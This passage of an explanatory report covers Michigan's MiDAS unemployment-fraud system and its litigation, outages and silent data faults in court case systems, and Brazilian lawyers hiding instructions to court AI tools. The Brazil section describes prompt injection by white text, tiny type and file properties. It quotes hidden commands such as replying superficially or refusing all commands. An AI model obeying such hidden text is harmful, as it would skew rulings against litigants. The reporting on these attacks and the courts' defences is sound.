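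Those who did read the letters had trouble understanding them. An earlier questionnaire had warned that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding, but the new one omitted the warning and gave no facts about the accusation. Two of the notices that followed had the same title and form number but different contents. One explained why the agency believed it had overpaid the claimant, but neither explained why the agency believed the claimant had acted intentionally. The notices also did not mention that people could appeal late if they had a good reason. Michigan's Auditor General later criticised the agency for not properly telling people why it had accused them, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported.

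Appeals resolved only 4,955 cases from the period, about 7% of the total. Even so, the backlog of unemployment appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The backlog had started to grow before MiDAS launched, so MiDAS was not its only cause.

Appealing on time did not always protect claimants either. In December 2014 the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who protested within the deadline. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that the hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 before resolving the dispute. In September it reviewed the evidence he had sent, found that he had been eligible, and returned the money. Disputes over deadlines lasted far longer. A claimant named Scott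 was still arguing before the Michigan Court of Appeals (2023) that her time to appeal should not have started until she actually knew of the accusation.

### Mathews v. Eldridge and MiDAS

American courts use *Mathews v. Eldridge* to decide how much procedure the Constitution requires before the state takes something away. In that case the government had stopped a man's disability benefits without a prior hearing, and the Supreme Court ruled that a full hearing afterwards was enough. It weighed three considerations:

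1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The private interest was substantial in Michigan, where the agency was taking wages and tax refunds from people who had recently been out of work and labelling them as fraudsters. Both Cahoo and Mendyk filed for bankruptcy with their MiDAS debts among their liabilities.

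The risk of error was very high, since the state later reversed 85% of the findings that the computer had made alone. Safeguards would have been valuable if they brought in new evidence, but an examiner's signature on the output of the same logic tree would have added little. A clear questionnaire would have cost almost nothing, and a phone call to the claimant and the employer could have established when the person had worked and how the mistake happened.

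On the other side, Michigan had a legitimate interest in recovering overpayments and keeping down its costs. But proper checks would have cost roughly $4.5 million, less than a quarter of what the state had to refund. This estimate assumes that an examiner needed two hours for each of the 40,195 cases and cost $100,000 a year. The work would have taken about 80,000 hours, or 45 years of staff time, which is about 24 people over the 22 months in which MiDAS decided cases alone. If both assumptions were doubled, the cost would still be below the refunds. The agency could also have asked for overpaid benefits back without accusing anyone of fraud. On these facts, the test seems to weigh clearly against MiDAS.

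### Officials, vendors and the state in court

The state settled an early lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to suspend collection under the automated system and review the findings (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. Because of the word "solely", an examiner who applies the old logic trees by hand might still satisfy the statute.

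Getting compensation was harder. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, claimants sued 19 agency employees and three contractors in federal court for denying them due process. American officials have "qualified immunity" from such claims unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. In 2019 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit allowed a due process claim against officials to continue. The court reasoned that any reasonable official would have known that cutting off benefits without notice or a hearing was unlawful, and that using a computer did not change this.

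In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* (2020), Lawson refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected, which eventually left four individuals in the case. All four had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them. The agency had sent them notices and given them a chance to appeal months or years before it took any money.

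The Sixth Circuit therefore granted immunity in 2023 to the last two officials, former agency director Sharon Moffett-Massey and policy director Stephen Geskey. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), the judges held only that no earlier case had clearly established that notices like the agency's were inadequate in these circumstances. They did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. They reasoned that due process depends so much on the facts that an official is less likely to have clearly violated it where no similar case exists. The flexibility of the *Mathews* test thus makes it harder for victims of a new kind of system to overcome immunity. The first agency to automate a procedure badly will rarely have a close precedent to guide it, and if courts grant immunity without ruling on the procedure, they create no precedent for later agencies.

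Private companies do not have qualified immunity. FAST Enterprises built MiDAS from its existing commercial software, and CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, advised the agency and managed the project. Both argued that the agency alone had set the rules. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Lawson rejected their attempts to end the case before trial.

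Lawson's reasoning about CSG shows how a consultant can share responsibility for a decision it has no power to make. CSG had recommended income spreading and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud. It had also helped write the request for bids, which required software that could decide every type of issue without staff. CSG had separately advised that an examiner should review the system's recommendations and that the questionnaire should state plainly that it concerned fraud, but the agency ignored both suggestions. He still thought the evidence could support a finding that CSG had foreseeably contributed to the harm.

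FAST had a stronger argument because it had coded logic trees that the agency supplied, but it had also promised that its product would comply with state and federal law. Lawson rejected its argument that it had relied on the law in good faith, since a Michigan statute already required the agency's representatives to examine unemployment claims and determine the facts. These rulings allowed the claims against both companies to continue without finding either liable, and the case against them was still pending when the Sixth Circuit ruled in 2023. The rulings suggest that a vendor cannot count on escaping liability by coding exactly what a public agency asks for.

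Geskey testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his superiors at the agency had not listened. Moffett-Massey had automatic fraud findings turned off after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the federal Labor Department told her that a machine was not allowed to make such findings. She replied that the agency's staff could find no such rule.

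Bauserman's case, which he brought against the state under the Michigan constitution, was more successful. In July 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can claim money from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, unless the constitution assigns enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied here. Two of the three dissenters objected that only the legislature should create a right to damages. The third, Justice Elizabeth Clement, objected that the majority had replaced an existing test when the claimants had not asked it to, and she would have denied damages under the old test. The class could include as many as 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek* (2022). The state later settled with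 the class. For a correlated failure, suing the state has an advantage over suing officials because claimants do not have to show which of many people was at fault.

### Claims in stolen names

Once the software stopped deciding alone, fraud penalties became rare. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that in 2018 it opened 4,506 investigations into claimants who had unreported pay or were not really unemployed. The investigations led to a total of $36,756 in penalties, not much more than MiDAS had charged Cahoo.

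Then the pandemic closed much of the economy. State of Michigan's *Gov. Whitmer solidifies anti fraud measures to protect unemployed workers* (2021) reports that new claims rose from about 5,000 a week to a peak of more than 388,000. Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed people and others outside the ordinary system. Applicants could certify their own eligibility and claim for past weeks. For several months, Congress also added $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefit.

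These rules suited criminals who held large collections of stolen personal data. In an ordinary claim, the former employer is notified and can object that the person never left, but a self-employed applicant has no employer to object. Criminals with thousands of stolen names could file claims in bulk with little extra effort and have the payments sent to accounts they controlled. In May 2020 the US Secret Service warned states about an organised ring that was doing this, often in the names of emergency workers, government staff and school employees. Because payments were fast, the money could be gone before the real person found out.

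Michigan also weakened its own defences. The Michigan Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity (2020) published a review by the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, which listed several changes:

- In March 2020 the agency suspended a 10-day hold that gave employers time to check a first claim.
- In April it removed all but one of the checks in Fraud Manager, the program that screened claims, because of concern that some were flagging too many honest people.
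- From 5 April to 19 May, a developer's mistake in the order of operations let the agency pay some claims before Fraud Manager had screened them.
- It moved fraud investigators to the work of paying claims.

The developer's mistake was clearly a shared fault, since one wrong sequence opened the same gap for any claimant for six weeks. The other changes were deliberate and made for strong reasons. Millions of people had lost their income, lawmakers were demanding faster payment, and Michigan ranked third among the states for the share of claims paid.

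### Losses and delays

Michigan Public's *Michigan paid up to $8.5 billion in fraudulent jobless claims* (2021) reported that Deloitte later estimated the state had paid between $8.4 billion and $8.51 billion in probably fraudulent claims from March 2020 to September 2021. In 2020 the agency had expected the total to be in the hundreds of millions. Deloitte also estimated that the state avoided paying a further $43.7 billion.

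Impostors account for $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion of the loss. The other $5.6 billion to $5.7 billion went to real claimants who appeared to have misrepresented their eligibility. The larger figure deserves more caution because it depends on judging people's intent from records, which MiDAS had done badly. Federal programmes bore about 97% of the total loss.

Some of the improper payments involved no deceit. According to Associated Press' *Michigan paid $8.5B in fraudulent pandemic jobless claims*, state auditors found that the agency had paid $3.9 billion to people it later ruled ineligible, a sum that partly overlaps with Deloitte's estimate. The agency's eligibility criteria for the pandemic programme had been too broad. SBAM's *Audit finds $3.9B in UIA overpayments*, published by a small-business association, describes a slide on which the agency's director presented a choice between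 speed and the risk of overpayment. Bridge Michigan (2021) reported that 648,000 people faced possible demands to repay benefits after the rules changed.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, estimates in *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) that fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion nationwide from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid. GAO extrapolated from a sample of payments, and the Labor Department thought the result was probably too high. By March 2023, states had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments and recovered $1.2 billion.

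When Michigan tightened its checks, honest claimants had to wait. In May 2020 the state had difficulty verifying identities and stopped payment on 640,000 claims, including 340,000 on which it had already paid benefits. Because staff would have needed at least a year to resolve them by hand at the usual pace, the agency loosened its identity checks until July, which made further fraud easier. Automatic screening later became much quicker. In April 2021 the agency held about 100,000 suspect claims within days and paid nothing on them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA Stops New Wave of Imposter Claims for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2021).

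An agency can hold a claim faster than it can resolve it. A state audit found about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, the news outlet of a free-market think tank. The agency had made no payment in nearly 80% of them. Many of these unpaid cases were presumably attempted fraud, but they also include the claims of any honest people still waiting for an answer.

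### Why a fixed filter fails when the mix changes

MiDAS accused too many honest people, while the pandemic defences let too many criminals through. Both failures depend partly on the base rate, the proportion of claims that are fraudulent. For example, a filter might screen a million claims, catching 90% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones.

| | 2% of claims fraudulent | 30% of claims fraudulent |
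|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 18,000 | 270,000 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 49,000 | 35,000 |
| Total flags | 67,000 | 305,000 |
| Share of flags that are false | 73% | 11% |

The lower rate is close to the State of Michigan's reported pre-pandemic average of 2.01%. The higher rate is invented but plausible. Deloitte's estimate of the loss is more than a fifth of the $39 billion that Michigan had paid by the end of 2021, even though the state's defences had blocked many fraudulent claims.

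The same filter therefore produces mostly false accusations in one period and mostly correct ones in the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains why:

odds of fraud after a flag = odds of fraud before × (share of fraud flagged ÷ share of honest claims flagged)

The filter multiplies the odds of fraud by 18 (0.90 ÷ 0.05). At a base rate of 2%, the odds start at 2 to 98 and rise to about 0.37 to 1, a 27% chance of fraud. At 30%, they start at 30 to 70 and rise to about 7.7 to 1, an 89% chance. To be 89% sure of fraud at the 2% base rate, the agency would need evidence 21 times as strong.

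A stricter threshold does not solve the problem if it stays fixed. Suppose the agency sets the filter to flag only 0.5% of honest claims, but it then catches just 60% of fraud. In quiet times it now flags 4,900 honest people instead of 49,000, but when 30% of claims are fraudulent, it misses 120,000 of them instead of 30,000. Attackers can raise the fraudulent share by filing more claims. Michigan's agency weakened its filter as fraud was rising, removing most of its checks in April 2020 and restoring them from late May.

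Attackers can also harm honest claimants without making the filter less accurate. If 420,000 fraudulent claims arrive alongside the 980,000 honest claims from the quiet period, the base rate of fraud is 30%. The original filter still wrongly flags 49,000 honest people, but they are now in a queue of 427,000 flagged claims instead of 67,000. If staff can examine 67,000 a year, clearing the queue takes more than six years. Wrongly flagged people are therefore much worse off, even though the share of flags that are false has fallen from 73% to 11%.

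The filter's 90% detection rate can also fall. Criminals learn which details trigger a flag and change them, and self-certification removes the employer's record that would have exposed a false claim. If 30% of claims were fraudulent and the filter caught only half of those, it would miss 150,000 fraudulent claims.

An agency can detect a change in the base rate by investigating a small random sample of claims every week, whether or not the filter has flagged them. Of 200 claims, about four would be fraudulent at the lower rate of 2% and about 60 at the higher one. The agency could then adjust the threshold and move staff before the queue grows. It can also limit the damage from false flags by choosing what happens to a flagged claim. At the 2% rate, nearly three-quarters of the people flagged are honest, so a flag may justify a brief hold and a phone call but cannot justify a finding of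 fraud with a fourfold penalty.

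## Break-ins and hidden faults in shared court computer systems

Robodebt and MiDAS went wrong because of the rules agencies gave them. A decision can also go wrong because of the computer system that holds the case file. Many courts keep filings, evidence and orders in case-management software, often with one system for a whole state or country. Even judges who decide every case themselves depend on it.

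A shared court computer system can fail in three ways. It can lose confidentiality, when people see records they have no right to see. It can lose availability, when people who need records cannot reach them. It can also lose integrity, when records become incomplete or incorrect. In the three main incidents below, the Kansas courts mostly lost availability, the US federal courts lost confidentiality, and the English tribunals lost integrity.

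### Kansas, October 2023

On 12 October 2023, attackers disabled the central computer systems of the Kansas courts. The outage affected the Supreme Court, the Court of Appeals and the district courts in 104 of the state's 105 counties. The Supreme Court called the incident a "sophisticated foreign cyberattack". Newsday reports that the attackers also stole data and threatened to publish it if the courts did not meet their demands.

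The courts stayed open by going back to paper. They also accepted filings by fax, but according to teiss, a cybersecurity news site, they could not take electronic payments, so filings that required a fee could not be faxed. The Hutch Post (2023) reported that anyone who wanted to search the district courts' records had to book an appointment to use a computer in Topeka. The case system came back in stages from December, more slowly than planned, and electronic filing did not return until the new year. Clerks then had to enter nearly three months of paper documents. They finished by May 2024, so clearing the backlog took longer than the outage.

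Johnson County, the most populous in Kansas, kept working because it ran its own filing and case-management system. This separation limited the damage, but the county's system could not take over the other counties' work because it had no copies of their files. The case is also a weak test of whether separate systems are more secure, because there is no public evidence that the attackers tried to enter Johnson County's.

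Kansas had already planned to move Johnson County onto the shared system in 2024, so an attack a year later might have stopped courts in all 105 counties. But the shared system also helped the courts recover. The Kansas Judicial Branch says about a dozen clerks from several districts helped other courts with their backlogs, which had been impossible when each district used its own software.

### The US federal courts, 2025

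Lawyers file documents in the American federal courts through a system called CM/ECF, and the public can read most of them through a related service, PACER. Judges seal some, including certain indictments, search warrants and trade secrets. On 7 August 2025, a day after Politico reported a breach, the judiciary acknowledged "escalated cyberattacks" on the system in a U.S. Courts statement, *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (2025). The hackers sought sealed documents in espionage and other sensitive cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack*.

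The judiciary did not say in its statement how many courts the hackers had reached, how long they had access or how anyone noticed them. At least some judges knew about the attacks before the public did. Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* (2025) quotes an order of 24 July in which the federal court for southern Florida cited cyberattacks as its reason for requiring sealed criminal documents on paper.

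Kansas had a central system, but the federal courts' CM/ECF is a patchwork of systems that different courts control, according to Fritze (2025) in *Federal judiciary says it is the victim of ‘escalated cyberattacks’*. Politico's sources still believed the breach had exposed data in several states. Separate copies of a program give little protection against a class break because they all share the same weakness. Johnson County was safer than a federal court with its own copy of CM/ECF because it used different software as well as different computers.

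The weaknesses were related to those behind an intrusion in 2020, according to a person familiar with the breach cited in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach* (2025). In June 2025, Judge Michael Scudder, who chairs the judiciary's technology committee, had told Congress that the systems were outdated and needed replacing. Britain's Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers for people who cannot afford them, was also hacked. City AM's *Scathing report blames MoJ for wasting public funds and failing justice system* reported that the hackers had access to the agency's data for four months, although the Ministry of Justice had listed the weaknesses on its risk register since 2021 and had spent more than £50 million on the systems.

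At least 14 federal courts changed their filing procedures in 2025, and several required paper for sealed documents. Some of these measures were temporary. The Eastern District of Missouri's *Notice Regarding Recent Cyber Attacks and the Court’s Response* (2025) ended that court's special filing rules on 25 September, about five weeks after they began. Lawyers there again file documents electronically, but only the court can open certain sensitive ones. Everyone else sees a placeholder with instructions to contact the court. This makes theft harder, but defence lawyers may have to wait longer for sealed documents they need.

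### One supplier, many courts

Several incidents in 2026 began at private companies that serve many courts. In March, an intruder entered C-Track, a case-management system owned by a subsidiary of Thomson Reuters. The company did not notice until 30 June, by which time the intruder had obtained files connected with courts in 11 American states, Ontario and the US Virgin Islands. *Thomson Reuters Cyberattack Hits North American Courts* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that these may include sealed documents. The courts had kept working normally, which helps explain how data theft can go unnoticed for months. New Hampshire saw a smaller version of the Kansas result. Its Supreme Court used C-Track and lost data, while its Superior and Circuit Courts did not use it and were unaffected (NHPR, *NH Supreme Court data breached in North American cybersecurity incident*, 2026).

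In October, an attack on the contractor BAE Systems stopped the Bankruptcy Noticing Center, which sends official notices for every federal bankruptcy court. Due process requires notice, and a creditor who never receives one can miss the deadline for making a claim. The outage could therefore affect cases even though the center decides none of them and the courts' own case system was intact. Courts in at least 14 states reported delays or temporary procedures, according to Cybernews' *Cyberattack throws US bankruptcy courts into chaos nationwide* (2026).

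A supplier's precautions can also cause an outage. In November, Journal Technologies detected suspicious activity and advised courts to take their online portals down while it investigated. Hindustan Times' *California court websites go offline after vendor flags possible cybersecurity threat* lists outages in California, Nevada, Washington state, Canada and Australia. The company had found no evidence that anyone had exposed criminal justice information. Switching off the portals was probably sensible, but courts on two continents lost online services because of one company's advice.

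### Missing evidence in England

HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS) runs the courts of England and Wales and tribunals across the UK. Its case-management software had a fault, not caused by an attack, that hid documents from people using a case file. The justice minister, Sackman (2025), in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, traced the problem to how different court services interacted with a shared database called Core Case Data. According to the Law Gazette, the fault lasted from 2020 until January 2025, when HMCTS finished repairing it.

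The tribunal for welfare benefit and child support appeals seems to have been affected most. According to the BBC's *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing*, medical records and other evidence were sometimes invisible in the files judges used. Sources also told the BBC that a different fault had removed more than 4,000 documents from hundreds of family cases, including some child protection cases.

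HMCTS says it identified the problem in 2023, but its technical staff had warned about data loss since 2019. A March 2024 briefing for its chief executive recorded an initial assessment that the fault was "very likely" to have affected outcomes. Staff then looked at some of the benefit tribunal's cases from the latest three months. They identified 609 with possible problems, examined 109, and found one where the effect might have been significant. HMCTS decided that the risk was low and that it needed no further checks. It also decided not to tell judges and lawyers, reasoning that this was "more likely to cause more harm than good".

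After an employee made a formal whistleblowing complaint, a senior IT specialist from the Prison Service investigated. The resulting report, circulated internally in November 2024, criticised HMCTS for reacting slowly and said nobody knew the extent of the damage. The public learned of the report only when someone leaked it to the BBC in 2025.

HMCTS replied that it had found no evidence that the fault had changed any outcome. Its best argument was that judges had another source of evidence. In a benefit appeal, the department that made the original decision prepares a bundle of documents for the hearing, and the claimant can add to it. HMCTS said that people at the hearing would notice if a document was missing. This check probably prevented many errors, but it works less well if the claimant doesn't know what the judge has seen.

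In October 2025, Sackman told Parliament in *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal* (2025) that HMCTS had reviewed 455 potentially affected cases and found one in which the judge confirmed that a missing document could have changed the result. HMCTS offered the parties the chance to ask for a new hearing and extended its checks to about 700,000 cases.

The Independent's *Hundreds of thousands of benefit cases to be checked for errors* applied the rate of one bad case in 455 to all 700,000 cases and suggested there might be around 1,500 bad ones. But the 455 were already under suspicion, so the rate among all cases should be lower. One bad case is also too few for a useful estimate. If the 455 were a random sample of the suspect cases, the 95% confidence interval for their rate would run from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 82. The total also depends on how many of the 700,000 are suspect.

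Paper files go missing too, so a fair assessment would compare paper and computer systems, but the figures for doing so are poor. The chair of HM Courts and Tribunals Service wrote in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) that its error rate is low by any measure. However, Sackman (2026), in *County Courts*, told Parliament that the government holds no central figures on lost filings in county court civil cases.

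### Why silent errors do the most harm

Everyone who used the Kansas system knew it was down. The federal breach was less visible and may have endangered people named in sealed documents, but it did not change the evidence judges saw. But when a medical report disappears from a file, the tribunal still holds a hearing and issues a decision with reasons. A claimant who reads that the evidence did not show a serious disability may conclude that the judge read the report and found it unconvincing.

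The usual ways of finding errors then fail. The claimant has no obvious ground for an appeal, and a supervisor who compares the decision with the file will find that they match. Few people complain, so managers see a low error rate and have little reason to investigate. When someone does find the fault, staff have to search through years of closed cases, and some claimants may have gone without money all that time.

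Telling judges early would have partly remedied the problem with little effort. A judge who knew about the fault could have begun each hearing by asking the claimant which documents they had sent. Britain's Serious Fraud Office was more open about a similar problem. Luxton explains in *Update on the Serious Fraud Office’s e-discovery review* that the office's old evidence software may have failed to unpack some files that contained other files, so investigators may never have seen the contents. The office announced this within about three months of discovering it, while it was still reviewing most of the roughly 20 cases involved. Its task was easier than that of HMCTS, which had to consider hundreds of thousands of cases.

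### When software reads the file

Official bodies are already encouraging tribunals to add AI to these systems. In March 2026, the Administrative Justice Council, which advises on the UK's tribunals, recommended AI tools for sorting cases and summarising documents, according to Solicitors Journal's *AJC releases report on tribunal digitisation*. A summary of an incomplete file can read as smoothly as a summary of a complete one, and it might omit the clue that would have alerted a judge to the gap, such as a doctor's letter that mentions a report missing from the file.

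If the software decides alone, the claimant has no hearing at which to point out a missing document. Suppose a fault hides a decisive document in each of 1,000 case files. If hearings reveal nine in ten of these gaps, judges will decide 100 cases without the document, whereas software that reads only the database will decide all 1,000 without it. A second model that reads the same files won't see the document either. An attacker who can alter the records also doesn't need to manipulate the model, because even a model that applies the law correctly will reach the wrong result if the facts it is given are false.

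Britain's electronic visas show how a data error can lead directly to a wrong official answer. Each time someone has to prove their immigration status, the system works it out again from dozens of databases. Computer Weekly's *Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors* reports that faulty data has left some people unable to prove their right to live in the UK. The Home Office says the vast majority of holders have no problems, but it has not published the number of errors.

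An automated system should therefore check that a file is complete before deciding the case. The agency could give each claimant a receipt for every document, store the list of receipts separately, and have the software compare that list with the file. If anything is missing, the software should stop and refer the case to a person. MiDAS instead treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud.

### What backups, logs and paper can restore

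A backup can restore records that attackers have deleted or locked, but only up to the time of the last copy, and it cannot undo a theft. It is also a poor remedy for a slow fault like the English one, because recent backups may contain the same damage and a clean copy from 2019 would lack every document filed since. Even a perfect copy would not reverse decisions judges had already made.

A tamper-evident log makes secret changes easier to detect. Each entry comes with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the entry and the hash before it:

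hash of entry 5 = H(entry 5, hash of entry 4)

Here H is a function that gives a completely different code, called a hash, if even one letter of its input changes. Someone who alters entry 3 therefore changes its hash and every later one. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so an outside body needs to keep copies of recent hashes. The log makes changes to records detectable, but restoring the original requires a backup.

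Such a log would have been of limited help in England. If the software failed to display a document that was still in the database, all the hashes would match. If the software overwrote a document, the log would record this as an ordinary change. HMCTS could still have used the log afterwards to list the files in which the software had overwritten something.

A court can work on paper during an outage only if its people still know how to do the work. Kansas had judges to decide cases and clerks to take filings, but an agency that has automated its decisions may have let most of its examiners go. Suppose its software normally decides 100,000 cases a year, and it has ten examiners left who can each decide 500 a year by hand. During a 12-week outage, about 23,000 cases would arrive and the examiners could decide about 1,150 of them, so the agency would need to know in advance which claimants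 could not wait.

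## Brazil's courts and hidden instructions to their AI tools

Brazil's courts have a backlog of about 80 million cases, according to Correio Braziliense. Luis Felipe Salomão, president of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), says in Veja's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* that Brazil has 18,000 judges. That is more than 4,400 pending cases per judge.

Courts have adopted language models to help with this load. A regional labour court in Porto Alegre developed Galileu, which organises the claims, replies and other documents in a case and helps judges and staff draft rulings. Showmetech reports that all of Brazil's labour courts use it. The STJ, which hears appeals on federal law, has STJ Logos to help its staff analyse appeals and prepare drafts. The Supreme Federal Court's older tool, Victor, sorts appeals, and its newer one, Maria, drafts summaries and case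 reports.

A survey that Salomão helped coordinate found that 60% of Brazilian courts used some form of AI in 2025. Rafael Leite, a federal judge who has worked on the judiciary's AI projects, thinks the real figure is probably 100%, because judges and staff also use outside chatbots on their own.

Courts accept documents from every litigant, so someone who wants to influence a language model that reads case files can do so without breaking into the courts' computers, which the attackers in Kansas had to do.

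### How a hidden instruction reaches the model

When a clerk asks a language model to summarise an appeal, the software extracts the appeal's words and adds them to the clerk's request. The model receives both as one continuous text and cannot reliably tell the clerk's words from the lawyer's. This makes prompt injection possible, because the model may obey a sentence in the appeal that is phrased as an order.

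A lawyer can hide an instruction to the AI tool from human readers by writing it in white on a white page. Extraction software typically keeps the characters but drops their colour, so the model receives the same text as if it were black. *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a guidance note from CIJMG, the research centre of the Minas Gerais state courts, lists other hiding places, including tiny type, file properties and invisible characters.

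Lawyers are supposed to try to persuade a court, but in documents that their opponents can read and answer. Opponents cannot answer a passage they cannot see, so hidden text undermines a fair hearing even if it contains only arguments.

Dierle Nunes, a law professor in Minas Gerais, warned in mid-2025 that lawyers might try hiding instructions to the courts' AI tools. In a BBC News Brasil report carried by Correio Braziliense, he said people thought the idea was fiction at the time.

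### The first cases

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará, fined two lawyers 10% of the value of their client's claim. According to OAB/MT, the Mato Grosso branch of the bar, the claim was for R$842,500.87 and the fine was about R$84,250. The ruling became public the next day. TecnoAndroid's *Prompt injection in tribunale* reports that the judge noticed something odd while Galileu was processing the claim, changed the colour of the type and found an instruction telling AI to reply to the claim superficially and leave the documents unchallenged.

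Defendants reply to claims, so the hidden instruction was most likely aimed at software that the defendant's lawyers might use. It made no difference, because the defendant never replied and the claimant won by default.

The two lawyers rejected the fine and said they had wanted to protect their client from AI. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the hidden instruction, which asked for a weak reply from the other side. The bar's Pará branch had suspended both lawyers but lifted one suspension at the end of May. A technical check had not confirmed that this lawyer had touched the file, according to Centrum.cz's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI*.

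On 19 May, a judge in São Paulo asked a lawyer to explain a hidden passage in a claim against a bank. The passage instructed any AI tool to grant free legal aid and urgent relief and to summon the defendant. The lawyer had filed the claim in 2025, so the passage had been in the file for months. The lawyer's firm said it was investigating and that many people worked on its documents.

The CIJMG's note of 5 May had already included the same sentence, word for word, as an example. Either news of the discovery had spread before the judge acted, or lawyers were copying a common template. A template would make the attack scalable, because reusing a sentence takes no effort and one that works on Galileu in one labour court could work in all of them.

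On 20 May, the STJ opened an internal inquiry into attempts to manipulate its own systems. By early June it had identified at least 11 cases from four states, according to *Prompt injection no TJMG* (Ferraz, 2026).

Ferraz also describes two cases in Minas Gerais. In Belo Horizonte, a lawyer hid an instruction to grant his requests without careful analysis. In Ibirité, another lawyer hid an instruction in the footers of a 20-page appeal so that any summary would favour his client over a bank. The bank's lawyers found it, and a judge fined the lawyer R$8,100 on 29 May. The lawyer called the text an accidental "technical residue". A template can repeat a footer on every page unnoticed, but someone still had to write the instruction favouring the claimant.

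### Fines in the higher courts

Lower courts continued to find hidden instructions over the following months. A judge in Paraíba fined one lawyer a total of R$32,800, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) records another attempt, which Galileu detected in a Bahia labour court.

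In September, an STJ panel also fined a municipality 10% of the value of its case because its lawyer's appeal contained a hidden command. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026) reports the case and also promotes a company's detection tool.

The Supreme Federal Court began voting on its first case involving hidden instructions to AI on 25 September. A lawyer had twice inserted the same hidden passage, which argued for his client and suggested the result he wanted. A tool built by the court's technology staff detected the attempt, according to Portal iG's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026). The lawyer admitted this and said that his client knew nothing about it and that he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not considered his argument. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado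 em primeiro caso*, reports that Justices Cristiano Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine him two minimum wages, or R$3,242. Zanin added that he does not use AI to analyse cases, so there may have been no AI analysis for the passage to influence.

Five days later, Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000 for a hidden line instructing a chatbot to refuse all commands. This might have stopped a tool from summarising the document, but it would not obviously have helped the client. The lawyer said a colleague had written the document and he had only filed it, according to Agência Brasil's *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (2026). Moraes did not accept this. Lawyers can pick up hidden text from a colleague's draft or a template, but whoever signs a document is well placed to check it first.

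A lawyer in Bahia hid instructions in a request to release a man accused of homicide and kidnapping, according to *Advogada tenta manipular IA do TJBA para conseguir soltura de acusado* (Wendel, 2026).

The size of the fine affects whether an attempt is worth the risk. Suppose an undetected instruction raises the chance of winning a claim the size of the Parauapebas one by five percentage points, which is worth about R$42,000 to the claimant's side. If detection removes that advantage, a fine of 10% of the claim makes the attempt unprofitable once courts catch more than a third of attempts. With a fine of R$5,000, they would have to catch more than 89%. This leaves out suspension and prosecution, which may worry lawyers more. The CIJMG argues that the worst cases could amount to procedural fraud, a crime under Brazilian law.

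### A hidden instruction in Connecticut

Courts that do not use AI to read filings can also receive hidden instructions. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut case ruled on 6 August 2026, the court ran no AI on the filings, and a person noticed the hidden text. In what appears to be the same case, TecnoAndroid reports that a clerk became suspicious because the spacing differed between documents, one of which contained a long hidden instruction. The court was lenient because the litigant was not a lawyer, but it now accepts their filings only on paper.

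The instruction could not work without a model to read it. But the clerk found it because its author had left uneven spacing, and a more careful author might have escaped notice. The instruction would still have been in the file if the court had later bought a summarising tool and run it on old files.

Paper filings are a good defence against instructions hidden in white text, because white letters leave no ink for a scanner to pick up. They do not help against visible wording designed to sway a model.

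### The CNJ's defences

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) supervises the administration of most of the country's courts. Its AI committee produced a technical paper on 27 May, and the full council adopted guidance based on it on 9 June. CNJ's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026) also endorses Proseg-IA, a planned national programme to protect court AI from deliberate manipulation. The main defences work as follows:

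1. **Treat filings as untrusted data.** The software labels everything from the case file as material to analyse, and records where each passage came from, before giving it to the model.
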